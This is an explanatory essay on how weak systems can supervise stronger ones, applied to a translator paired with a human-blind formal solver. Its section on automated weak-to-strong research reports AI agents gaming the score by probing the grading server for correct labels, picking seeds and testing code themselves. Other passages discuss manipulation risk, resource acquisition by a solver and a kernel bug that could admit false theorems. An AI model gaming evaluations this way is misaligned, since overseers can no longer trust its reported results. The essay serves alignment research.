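# How large a capability gap between a translator and a formal solver can work: evidence from weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching

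## What the translator and the solver do, and how the gap between them is measured

One proposal for making advanced AI safer divides the work between two systems. A *solver* takes a problem stated in a formal language, one with exact rules, such as algebra, a temporal logic or the proof language Lean, and returns a solution or a proof. A *translator*, which is a language model, talks with people, writes their requests as formal problems and puts the solver's results into everyday language. In the version of most interest for safety, the solver is *human-blind*, meaning that its developers train it without data about people so that it has no model of human language, wishes or behaviour. The translator needs such a model, so the proposal keeps it weaker than the solver. How much weaker it can be before the pairing stops working is an open question that almost nobody has tested directly. The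 nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a weaker party, human or machine, trains, supervises or questions a stronger one.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital ward manager needs a rota for seven nurses over two weeks. The manager types: three nurses every morning, two every night, nobody on a morning straight after a night, and share the nights fairly. The translator numbers the nurses and the days. It lets x(n, d) be 1 if nurse n works the night of day d and 0 otherwise, and lets y(n, d) do the same for mornings. The request becomes four conditions:

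- for every day d, x(1, d) + … + x(7, d) = 2
- for every day d, y(1, d) + … + y(7, d) = 3
- for every nurse n and day d, x(n, d) + y(n, d + 1) ≤ 1
- for every nurse n, x(n, 1) + … + x(n, 14) = 4

The translator interpreted "fairly" as the 4 in the last line, because fourteen nights with two nurses each make 28 night shifts, or four per nurse. The solver receives only these lines and needs no information about nurses. It returns a table of zeros and ones. A short program confirms that the table meets the conditions, and the translator sends the manager a rota with names on it.

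Suppose the table puts the same two nurses on all four weekend nights and spreads the ten weekday nights over the other five. Everyone works four nights and every condition holds, but no manager would call the rota fair. The conditions also let a nurse work the morning and the night of the same day, which the manager never thought to rule out. In both cases the conditions are a *misstatement*, a well-formed formal statement that differs from what the person meant. A stronger solver wouldn't help, because it would only be faster at finding a rota that fits the wrong conditions.

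The translator must therefore also check whether the formal statement matches what the manager had in mind. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats this check as the central bottleneck in the same task for software, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". One remedy it surveys is to ask the user about concrete test cases. On the ward, the translator could show the manager the most lopsided rota that the conditions permit. The solver could produce this rota, since "give one nurse as many weekend nights as possible" is itself a formal problem, but the translator or the manager would have to think of looking at weekends.

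*ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, cites a result that deciding whether a translation preserves meaning is undecidable. This means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, though people can still inspect a particular statement. The proof relies on the unsolvability of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians have shown that no such method exists.

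The translator's remaining job is to report the result, which is easy when the solver finds a rota. But suppose one nurse falls ill, leaving six who can each work at most four nights. They can cover only 24 of the 28 night shifts, so the solver returns a proof that no rota exists, and the translator has to explain which of the manager's wishes conflict. This proof is one line of arithmetic, but a solver far more capable than its translator might return a proof the translator cannot follow. The manager would then learn that the rota is impossible without learning what to give up.

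### Why some researchers want the solver human-blind

The main argument for keeping a system blind to human judgement is that audits of its work are then more reliable. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an AI system that designs a city's mass transit, with people inspecting the design before anyone builds it. If the system has a model of human judgement, its design may partly reflect what inspectors tend to approve, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. A design that looks good is therefore better evidence of a good design when the system has no such model. They compare this with exams, where a high mark is weaker evidence of understanding from a student who has studied past papers than from one who has studied the subject.

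Their other main worry is manipulation. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a developer's mistake could produce the manipulative one. A related argument is that, when monitoring a strong system's internal computation, it is probably easier to detect whether the system is modelling people at all than whether it is doing so to help or to deceive them.

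Keeping the solver human-blind, however, means giving up human oversight of how it reasons. Developers can reward a system for results alone, or they can also have people comment on its reasoning. Those comments contain a good deal of information about people, which a system trained on them will absorb. A human-blind solver therefore has to learn from scored results, and it may arrive at methods that no person would recognise or know how to supervise. That risk is hard to weigh against the risk of a solver learning about people, because the two are different in kind.

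A solver somewhat more capable than people would have difficulty deceiving them without a model of them. This obstacle looks much weaker for a vastly more capable solver with goals of its own. More resources would help with almost any goal, and acquiring them means learning about the outside world, including people. A solver could also build a second system that is not confined to formal problems, while considering only formal problems itself. A narrow output helps to some extent, because a solver has little room to act on what it has learned if it can only produce a table of zeros and ones, and more if it can produce a blueprint for a machine.

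Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a human-blind system is hard to put to use. Somebody has to turn vague human tasks into exact ones that make no reference to people, and their position calls for this to be done by people alone or by systems that do not model people either. The translator breaks that condition, since it models people by design. Using one is a bet that a model of people is tolerable in a system too weak to do much harm with it. The permissible gap matters because, if the pairing works only when the translator is nearly as capable as the solver, the translator will have the dangerous combination of great ability and knowledge of people. Some information about people is likely to reach the solver in any case, because even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. For example, thousands of problems about fourteen-day periods and limits on consecutive shifts would give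 the solver some evidence about the people behind them.

The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, divides the work similarly, but its solver is not blind to human concepts. As Dalrymple (2024) describes it in *Safeguarded AI*, AI models help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. Teams of people audit the mathematical model. Other AI models search for a proof that a controller keeps the risk of harm below a set bound, and a proof checker verifies the proof. All the AI components start from pretrained frontier models, which learned from human text. Success would therefore be encouraging evidence that formal statements can serve as an interface, but it would not show whether a solver can do its part without any human concepts.

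### What a proof checker settles

Checking the rota meant substituting numbers, but checking a proof of a theorem requires a *proof checker*, a program that mechanically confirms that the proof establishes the theorem's formal statement. In Lean, a proposition is a type, roughly in the programmer's sense, and a proof is a term of that type. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the term by applying the typing rules, which takes no insight into why the theorem is true.

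On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the language model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The formal statement takes up a few lines: every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Only the first of these checks required mathematical judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib.

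A critic, Nielsen, found that a geometric condition on the route to the theorem was defined simply as "true", and concluded that the whole proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive of 175,187 files, which took 52 hours, and traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Nielsen was right about the condition, but the proof still holds, because an intermediate step that contributes nothing cannot undo a conclusion that a sound checker has accepted. A translator can therefore rely on the theorem without anyone having to understand the solver's intermediate steps, or even find them sensible.

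Schiller separates three questions: whether the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement is faithful to the intended claim. No checker can settle the third. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) draws the "trust boundary" at the kernel. If a translator drops a hypothesis, or writes natural numbers where the person meant integers, the kernel may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was short and experts had already examined it, whereas no library has a vetted version of a ward manager's idea of fairness.

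The soundness of the software is a smaller worry, but a stronger solver would presumably be more likely to find a hole in it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what users must still trust after the strictest recommended check, including Lean's logic, the kernel's code and the sandbox that contains untrusted files. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 developers fixed a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became really good at finding such bugs during 2026, though Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. The defence is to run several independent checkers, including Breitner's own, which other software has formally verified.

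How hard it is for the translator to report a result depends on the question as much as on the solver. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the Lean checks do not explain the argument, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The translator can say in one word whether the hypothesis is true, but explaining why would take much longer.

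### Three measures of the gap

Researchers describe a *capability gap*, meaning how much more able the stronger system is, in several ways that need not agree.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The gap is the ratio between the two systems' training compute, often given in powers of ten. This ratio is convenient, but it doesn't measure what the systems learned to do from that training.

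*Task accuracy* is the share of problems in a fixed test that a system gets right. The gap is the difference between the translator's and the solver's task accuracy, in percentage points.

An *Elo rating*, which comes from chess, is a score computed from wins and losses. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Without draws, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of games, and a player with a 400-point lead about 91%.

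Take an invented pair of language models:

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 10^23 | 10^26 | 1,000-fold |
| Accuracy, school arithmetic | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| Accuracy, olympiad proofs | 5% | 80% | 75 points |
| Elo rating in a negotiation game | 1000 | 1100 | 100 points |

The two models are far apart in compute and on olympiad proofs. They are close on school arithmetic, at least in percentage points, though the stronger model makes a quarter as many errors. In the negotiation game, the weaker model still wins about a third of the time.

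The gap is even harder to measure between a translator and a human-blind solver. Even if both had the same training compute, the solver would be far better at proving theorems but couldn't read the manager's message at all. An Elo comparison would need a game that both can play, perhaps a race to prove formal statements, but that game wouldn't test how well the translator does its own job. Calling the solver a hundred times stronger therefore means very little unless the task is specified. The translator's skill at writing and checking statements may matter more than the size of the gap on any scale.

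### Training a stronger system, or only instructing it

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a less capable overseer reliably supervise a more capable system. In much of this research, the weaker party helps train the stronger one. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, for instance, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. But the translator does not train the solver. It only gives the solver a task and reads the output. The solver gets its skill from training on problems that a machine can score.

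Bad labels alter the stronger model itself and can affect everything it does afterwards, whereas a bad formal statement spoils one answer. But a strong language model may still work out what the labeller meant by a sloppy label, because it already has the concept, while a human-blind solver will solve a misstatement exactly as written.

How far a given study bears on the pairing therefore depends on the answers to three questions:

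- *Does the weaker party label, ask or judge?* The translator mostly asks. It judges whether a statement is right, but it can leave the proof to a checker.
- *Does the stronger party already share human concepts?* If it does, it may be repairing the weaker party's mistakes in a way that a human-blind solver could not.
- *Can a machine check the output?* If not, the weaker party has to assess work that may be beyond it, a burden which formal problems largely remove.

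In *sandwiching* experiments, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and researchers score the result using experts or known answers. When people judge a language model's answers to ordinary questions, these experiments differ from the pairing of translator and solver in all three respects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much closer to that pairing. A person asked for the proof and a machine could check it, but Claude had learned from human text and could make sense of a loosely worded instruction before there was a formal statement.

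## Experiments in which weak models train strong ones

Much of the evidence on how a weak system can guide a much stronger one comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began at OpenAI in 2023 (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024). They were concerned that people would one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. No such general system existed at the time, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

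### The design and the score

For each task, the researchers train a small pretrained model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels and then use it to label new examples. They train a large pretrained model, the *strong student*, only on those labels, including the wrong ones. To find out what the large model could have achieved, they also train a separate copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. The copy's score is the *strong ceiling*.

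Researchers usually report the outcome as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has made up 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct.

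Because PGR is a fraction of a gap, it can move in the opposite direction to accuracy. A student that scores 86%, with a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling of 90%, has a PGR of only 0.2, although it is much more accurate than the student in the first example. PGR also doesn't account for how well the student could do the task before training. If the large model in the first example had scored 80% before training, the weak labels would have made it worse, but PGR would still be 0.5. The preprint of the same paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), reports that some students with much weaker supervisors did score below the same model with no training on the task.

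### What happened as the gap widened

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing across three kinds of task, but the size of the gap between them had a different effect in each kind of task.

The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers. PGR on these tasks stayed above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. With the supervisor held fixed, PGR rose as the student grew, so a wider gap did not lower PGR and may have raised it.

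In the chess task, the model had to give the best first move in a puzzle position. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. PGR could exceed 40% at small gaps, but it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. With the weakest supervisors, students' accuracy hardly changed with size while the ceiling kept rising, so the weak labels were not bringing out the larger students' extra ability. As a hypothetical example, suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and students of every size solve 40%. As the ceiling rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, PGR falls from 50% to 25% to 17%.

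The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, and these comparisons came from the training of ChatGPT. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even at fairly small capability gaps. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the predictions and did not use them to train a chatbot, which might have exposed further weaknesses.

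Students fell short partly because they copied their supervisors' mistakes. On all three tasks, student and supervisor agreed more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 20%. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising because a larger model should find it easier to fit any set of labels. Longer training made the copying worse. When the gap was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment required correct labels, which nobody would have in the real case. More weak labels are therefore not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong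 Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments from 2025 in which enough weak labels removed the student's advantage, even with a large gap between the models.

### Two ways across a wide gap

One remedy is to let the student keep its own opinion. Plain training penalises the student whenever it departs from the weak label. The *confidence loss* adds a penalty for departing from the answer that the student already favours:

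loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student gives it 5%. Plain training pulls the student toward 70%, and so toward answering "yes". With α at 0.5, the two penalties pull it toward 35%, halfway between the weak label's 70% and the 0% that represents the student's own "no", so it keeps answering "no".

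With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when its supervisor was only at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It can work only if the student's confident answers tend to be right where the supervisor's are wrong, which is more likely when the student is much more capable than the supervisor and already knows the subject.

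For chess, Burns and colleagues used *bootstrapping*, which splits one wide gap into several narrow ones. They placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the smaller model, which labelled puzzles for the larger one, which labelled them for the student. Accuracy then kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off, and the largest students gained most. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. They guess that it is worthwhile only where PGR falls as the gap widens, as it did in chess. Results from three links are weak evidence about how a long chain of overseers would perform.

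Neither idea improved reward modelling as much as first training the student on the ChatGPT conversations without any ratings, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The authors had suspected that the difference between a good and a bad reply was not prominent enough in the student's internal representations for the student to learn it from weak labels.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

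Burns and colleagues name two differences between their setup and the future case, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Both could make their results look too good. One is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors. A model trained on a vast amount of human text will be very good at predicting what a person would say. When people label its training examples, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, errors included, even when it could do better. The large students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's errors.

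The other difference is that the pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form. For instance, web forums contain science questions much like those in one of the datasets. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out an ability that people had already demonstrated in writing, whereas no text would demonstrate a superhuman one. The researchers checked how much this mattered by running a test with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for much stronger models that had learned from unlabelled images alone. PGR was between about 40% and 60%. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a student never met in text, although these students had learned from pictures like those they had to classify.

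Both points differ in importance if the solver is human-blind. Such a solver would be poorly equipped to imitate human labellers, which is an advantage, but it would also lack most of the ready-made concepts that weak labels bring out in a language model.

### An automated search for better methods

Later work has achieved a much higher PGR, at least for one pair of models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* summarised the results in April 2026. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a newer model, had 4 billion. The task was to say which of two chatbot replies is better. Burns and colleagues had recovered about a tenth of the gap on the same kind of task.

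Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent ran its own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

One of their more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several phrasings and both orders of the replies, and turns the answers into a probability. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of questions, such as those where the supervisor is unsure or where the student's answers change with the phrasing, and combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student's answers give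 reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, A has a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and B a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so A is still more likely to be better, at 73%. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the weights are 0.04 and 0.19, and B is more likely, at 83%. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, its new answers improve the estimate of the supervisor's errors, and the cycle runs twice.

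A method that reached 0.93 relies even more on the student. It searches the student's internal activity, without labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. The pattern does not show which side is better, so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then uses the labels again to choose and weight training examples. Finally, it adjusts the student until its answers are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places. These methods draw on much more of the student's own knowledge than the confidence loss did.

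That dependence showed when the researchers applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems are correct. They allowed some retuning but no changes to the methods. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, the latter still twice the PGR of the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but did harm in code. It relies heavily on what the student can judge without training, and this student was much worse at judging code.

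The researchers applied the label-correcting method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, though the technical report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78. The base model's preferences between real production replies were too weak to use for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, because the model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The trial covered only one method and one way of asking, so a better attempt might succeed.

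The agents also gamed the measure. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up. On the programming task, they ran the programs against their own tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even an honest search could use the test score as a guide, and 0.97 is probably slightly too high. The tests on mathematics and code are better evidence that the best method has a real effect.

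### Later studies that vary the gap

The agents worked with a single pair of models, so their results do not show how PGR depends on the gap. Other recent studies vary the gap, but most change the supervisor at the same time. When the supervisor shrinks and the student stays the same, the gap widens but the labels also get worse, so it is hard to tell which change made the results worse. Studies that keep the weaker system fixed and make the stronger one larger are more informative about a translator paired with increasingly strong solvers.

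Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, allow that comparison over a modest range. They worked on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of real text. Their students also learned to match the probabilities that a second model, the teacher, gave to each possible next word. All the models in the comparison trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their sizes is roughly the ratio of their training compute. With the smallest teacher, of 0.7 billion parameters, the students changed as follows against the same models trained without a teacher:

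| Student's parameters | Size relative to teacher | Benchmark accuracy | Prediction of text like the training text | Prediction of other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1× | +1.3% | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.4× | +0.7% | −0.3% | +1.6% |
| 3.8 billion | 5.4× | +0.3% | −1.8% | +0.3% |
| 8.0 billion | 11× | −0.3% | −3.2% | +1.4% |

The gain in benchmark accuracy shrank steadily as the gap widened and disappeared at an elevenfold gap, while the prediction of unfamiliar text showed no clear trend. Better teachers helped the largest student more, raising its benchmark accuracy by 0.6%, 1.8% and 3.1% with teachers of 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters.

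An elevenfold gap is far smaller than the ten-million-fold range that Burns and colleagues tested, yet their students still gained on language tasks. The two results are compatible because those students had finished pretraining before they were trained on weak labels, while Lu and Liu's students were still acquiring their basic knowledge. A weak teacher is a poor substitute for real text at that stage. Teachers this weak helped most when their signal had only a small weight in training, so Lu and Liu's study does not test weak supervision on its own.

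In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how much a student model needs to know beforehand. They took 471 snapshots of two models of about 7 billion parameters at successive points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on a 1-billion-parameter supervisor's labels of which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. The early snapshots did worse than their supervisor despite being several times its size. Later ones did better than the supervisor, but their accuracy eventually stopped improving and only fluctuated. The researchers attribute this limit to errors in the weak labels.

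A different approach draws on two weak models at once. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) starts with a small chatbot in two versions, before and after training on human preferences. To produce examples for the strong model, it favours words that became more likely between the two versions:

score = (1 − α) × log(p_after / p_before) + α × log(p_after)

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 in both versions, while another rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after preference training. With α at 0.4, the first scores −0.28 and the second 0.18, so the second ranks higher, although the trained version alone would rank the first higher. The scoring is meant to cancel out habits common to both versions and keep the effect of the preference training. A filter removes words to which the trained version gives a low probability. The strong model is trained on the resulting replies and then trained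 to prefer them to its own.

With 3-billion-parameter supervisors, the average win rate on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 52.7% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 26.5% to 41.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the same students directly on the trained supervisor's replies left their win rates about the same, while training them on the untrained supervisor's replies lowered the rates sharply. The confidence loss also lowered them, to 25.3% and 16.0%, so its success with two-answer questions evidently does not extend to writing whole replies.

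The study found larger gains when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But a 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from a 3-billion-parameter supervisor than a 3-billion-parameter student did from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, although the size ratios are nearly the same. The size ratio alone is therefore a poor predictor, and the supervisor's quality and the student's ability each matter separately.

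*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to problems with checkable answers. At each word, the method subtracts a worse small model's predictions from a better one's and adds the difference to the predictions of the student's original version. The student then trains toward the sum. The better small model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 14.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the worse, with 0.6 billion, solved 1.7%. This training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter student from 17.0% to 23.0%, higher than it could have reached by imitating either small model. On coding problems, the student gained only about one percentage point.

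In another of their experiments, which model counts as weaker depends on whether the gap is measured by size or accuracy. The teacher, the better of the small models, was smaller than the student but had been trained on mathematics with automatic scoring. It solved 48.8% of the problems, while the student again started at 17.0%, almost 32 points lower. After training, the student reached 51.8%, slightly above its teacher. Yu and colleagues leave open how far weaker sources can improve a student before the gains stop.

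Even a gap in accuracy does not determine the outcome, which also depends on which errors the student picks up. Li and Cai (2026) give a theoretical example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* where two sets of supervisors are equally inaccurate, but students of one set end up with twice the error of students of the other.

### What carries over to a solver with a proof checker

Chess is the closest of these tasks to a formal solver's work, because its rules are exact and every puzzle has a best move that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It is also the task on which larger students recovered a smaller and smaller share of the performance they could have achieved when the supervisor stayed the same. If a translator and solver behaved the same way, the translator could make use of only a slightly stronger solver, or would need intermediate models between the two.

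There are good reasons to doubt that these results would extend to a program built for chess. The chess student in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was a language model that handled positions and moves as text. The preprint notes that its pretraining data included records of games, with the moves that people had played and not necessarily the best ones. The chess tests in *Trust Functions* (2026) also use language models, which read the position as a list of pieces and squares. Such a student has already learned some chess, and the weak labels have to draw it out. A program built for chess can learn by playing against itself and does not need a weak player's opinion of the best move.

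A solver working in Lean also has correct labels to learn from, because the proof checker labels every proof correctly, however far the proof lies beyond the translator's understanding. A solver trained on those labels is therefore much more like the ceiling model than the student. The agents in Anthropic's study found the same advantage when they ran the programs they were supposed to judge from weak labels. That was cheating because the experiment was about learning from a weak supervisor, but training on such checks is normal for a solver.

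The translator's mistakes would do little damage to this training. If the translator drops a hypothesis and the solver proves the resulting statement, the solver has still learned something true. If the resulting statement is false, the solver's effort is wasted unless it disproves the statement, which is also worth learning.

Even with reliable verdicts, a solver that never finds a proof learns little about what to try next, because it gets only rejections. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined language models trained on automatically scored answers when there were few problems, the scores were noisy, or a substitute score was used. Some models learned nothing that held up on new problems. They first needed training on worked-out reasoning, and further pretraining strengthened the effect. A human-blind solver would need another starting point, such as easy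 problems or proofs found by older software.

Training the translator unavoidably relies on weak judgement, because someone has to tell it whether a formal statement matches what the person meant, and no checker can do this. Of the three tasks in the original experiments, reward modelling had the lowest PGR and is the most similar to this one, because the model also has to learn what people want from imperfect labels. The relevant gap is between the translator and whoever labels its examples, and a stronger solver does not change it. Keeping the translator weak therefore not only limits the harm it could do but also helps people label its work, because they are better at labelling the work of a system that is not far ahead of them.

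Shared blind spots remain a danger even when the gap is narrow. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong student can be confidently wrong on exactly the examples its supervisor does not understand, and that average accuracy hides these errors. If the people who label rotas for the translator never think about weekends, it may learn that "fairly" means four equal night shifts, and it would have no reason to ask the ward manager.

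## Why a student can outdo its teacher, and whether a human-blind solver could

A large enough student could copy every weak label, and it would then be exactly as inaccurate as its supervisor. Since 2024, researchers have proved several results about when a student does better than that. The proofs cover models far simpler than a language model, so the formulas will not predict the accuracy of any real system. But they show what a student must already have before weak labels can help it, and this is where a human-blind solver differs most from a language model.

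### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as a quality score for a chatbot's reply. They measure error as the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. The same average, taken between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels, is the *misfit*. Under certain conditions,

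student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. If the student reproduces every one of the supervisor's labels, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

For example, suppose two replies are paraphrases of each other and both deserve a score of 1. The supervisor scores them 1.4 and 0.8, a mean squared error of (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10. The student learned in pretraining to treat paraphrases alike, so it has to give both the same score, and the one closest to the labels is 1.1. Its misfit to the labels is 0.09 and its error is 0.01, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student improved on its supervisor because it could not reproduce the mistaken difference between the two labels.

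The theorem requires the student to find the available function that comes closest to the weak labels. The available functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. That holds when developers freeze a pretrained model and train only a final linear layer, which is common practice. One of the available functions must also give the true answers. The proof treats predictions as points in space and squared error as squared distance. Training finds the point nearest the weak labels that the student can reach. If the student can also reach the point representing the true answers, Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

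The last condition matters most for a human-blind solver. Suppose the two replies really do deserve 1.4 and 0.8, despite their similar wording. The supervisor is now exactly right, but the student still gives both 1.1 and has an error of 0.09. For students of this kind, Li and Cai derive an exact formula:

gain = (part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent) − (part of the truth that the student cannot represent)

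The gain is 0.09 in the first case and −0.09 in the second. The misfit is the same in both, so a student's disagreement with its supervisor is a sign of progress only if the student's way of describing the inputs suits the task. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for students that can only approximate the truth, with an added error term that disappears as the approximation improves.

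A model's internal description of an input is its *representation*, and the quantities that make it up are *features*. Charikar and colleagues attribute the difference between weak and strong models mainly to the quality of their representations. They compare the strong model to someone who already speaks Spanish and French and is learning Italian. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the chemical properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit. When data were scarce, a less expressive model could learn the better representation. They argue that this model should then count as the stronger one, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing the student.

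Mulgund and Pabbaraju's *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to classification, where the answer is a category. It also relaxes the convexity condition, which adds another error term.

### Mistakes that a student cannot copy

In the example with two replies, the student could not copy a mistake without treating paraphrases differently. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build a general account on this idea and test it on film reviews. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the two counts are equal.

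A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving a large weight to those two words and none to any other, but then it learns nothing beyond the rule. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the representations of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. The rule labels a positive review that begins "I expected something horrible" as negative, but it labels some paraphrases of that review correctly. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can match the wrong label only by getting those paraphrases wrong too, which raises its training loss more than ignoring the wrong label would.

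This works only if the mislabelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues measure this with a number c. If c is 0.85, any sizeable group of correctly labelled reviews, say 40% of them, has paraphrases among at least 34% of the mislabelled ones. They estimated c for each class and compared the rule with the worst of five trained students:

| True class of the review | Estimated c | Rule's error | Student's error |
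|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. This is consistent with the theory, which put upper limits on the student's error of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. On reviews where the two words appeared equally often, which the student never saw in training, its error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. The same student can evidently improve on a supervisor for one kind of input and not for another, though this evidence comes from a single dataset with a very simple supervisor, and estimating c requires correct labels.

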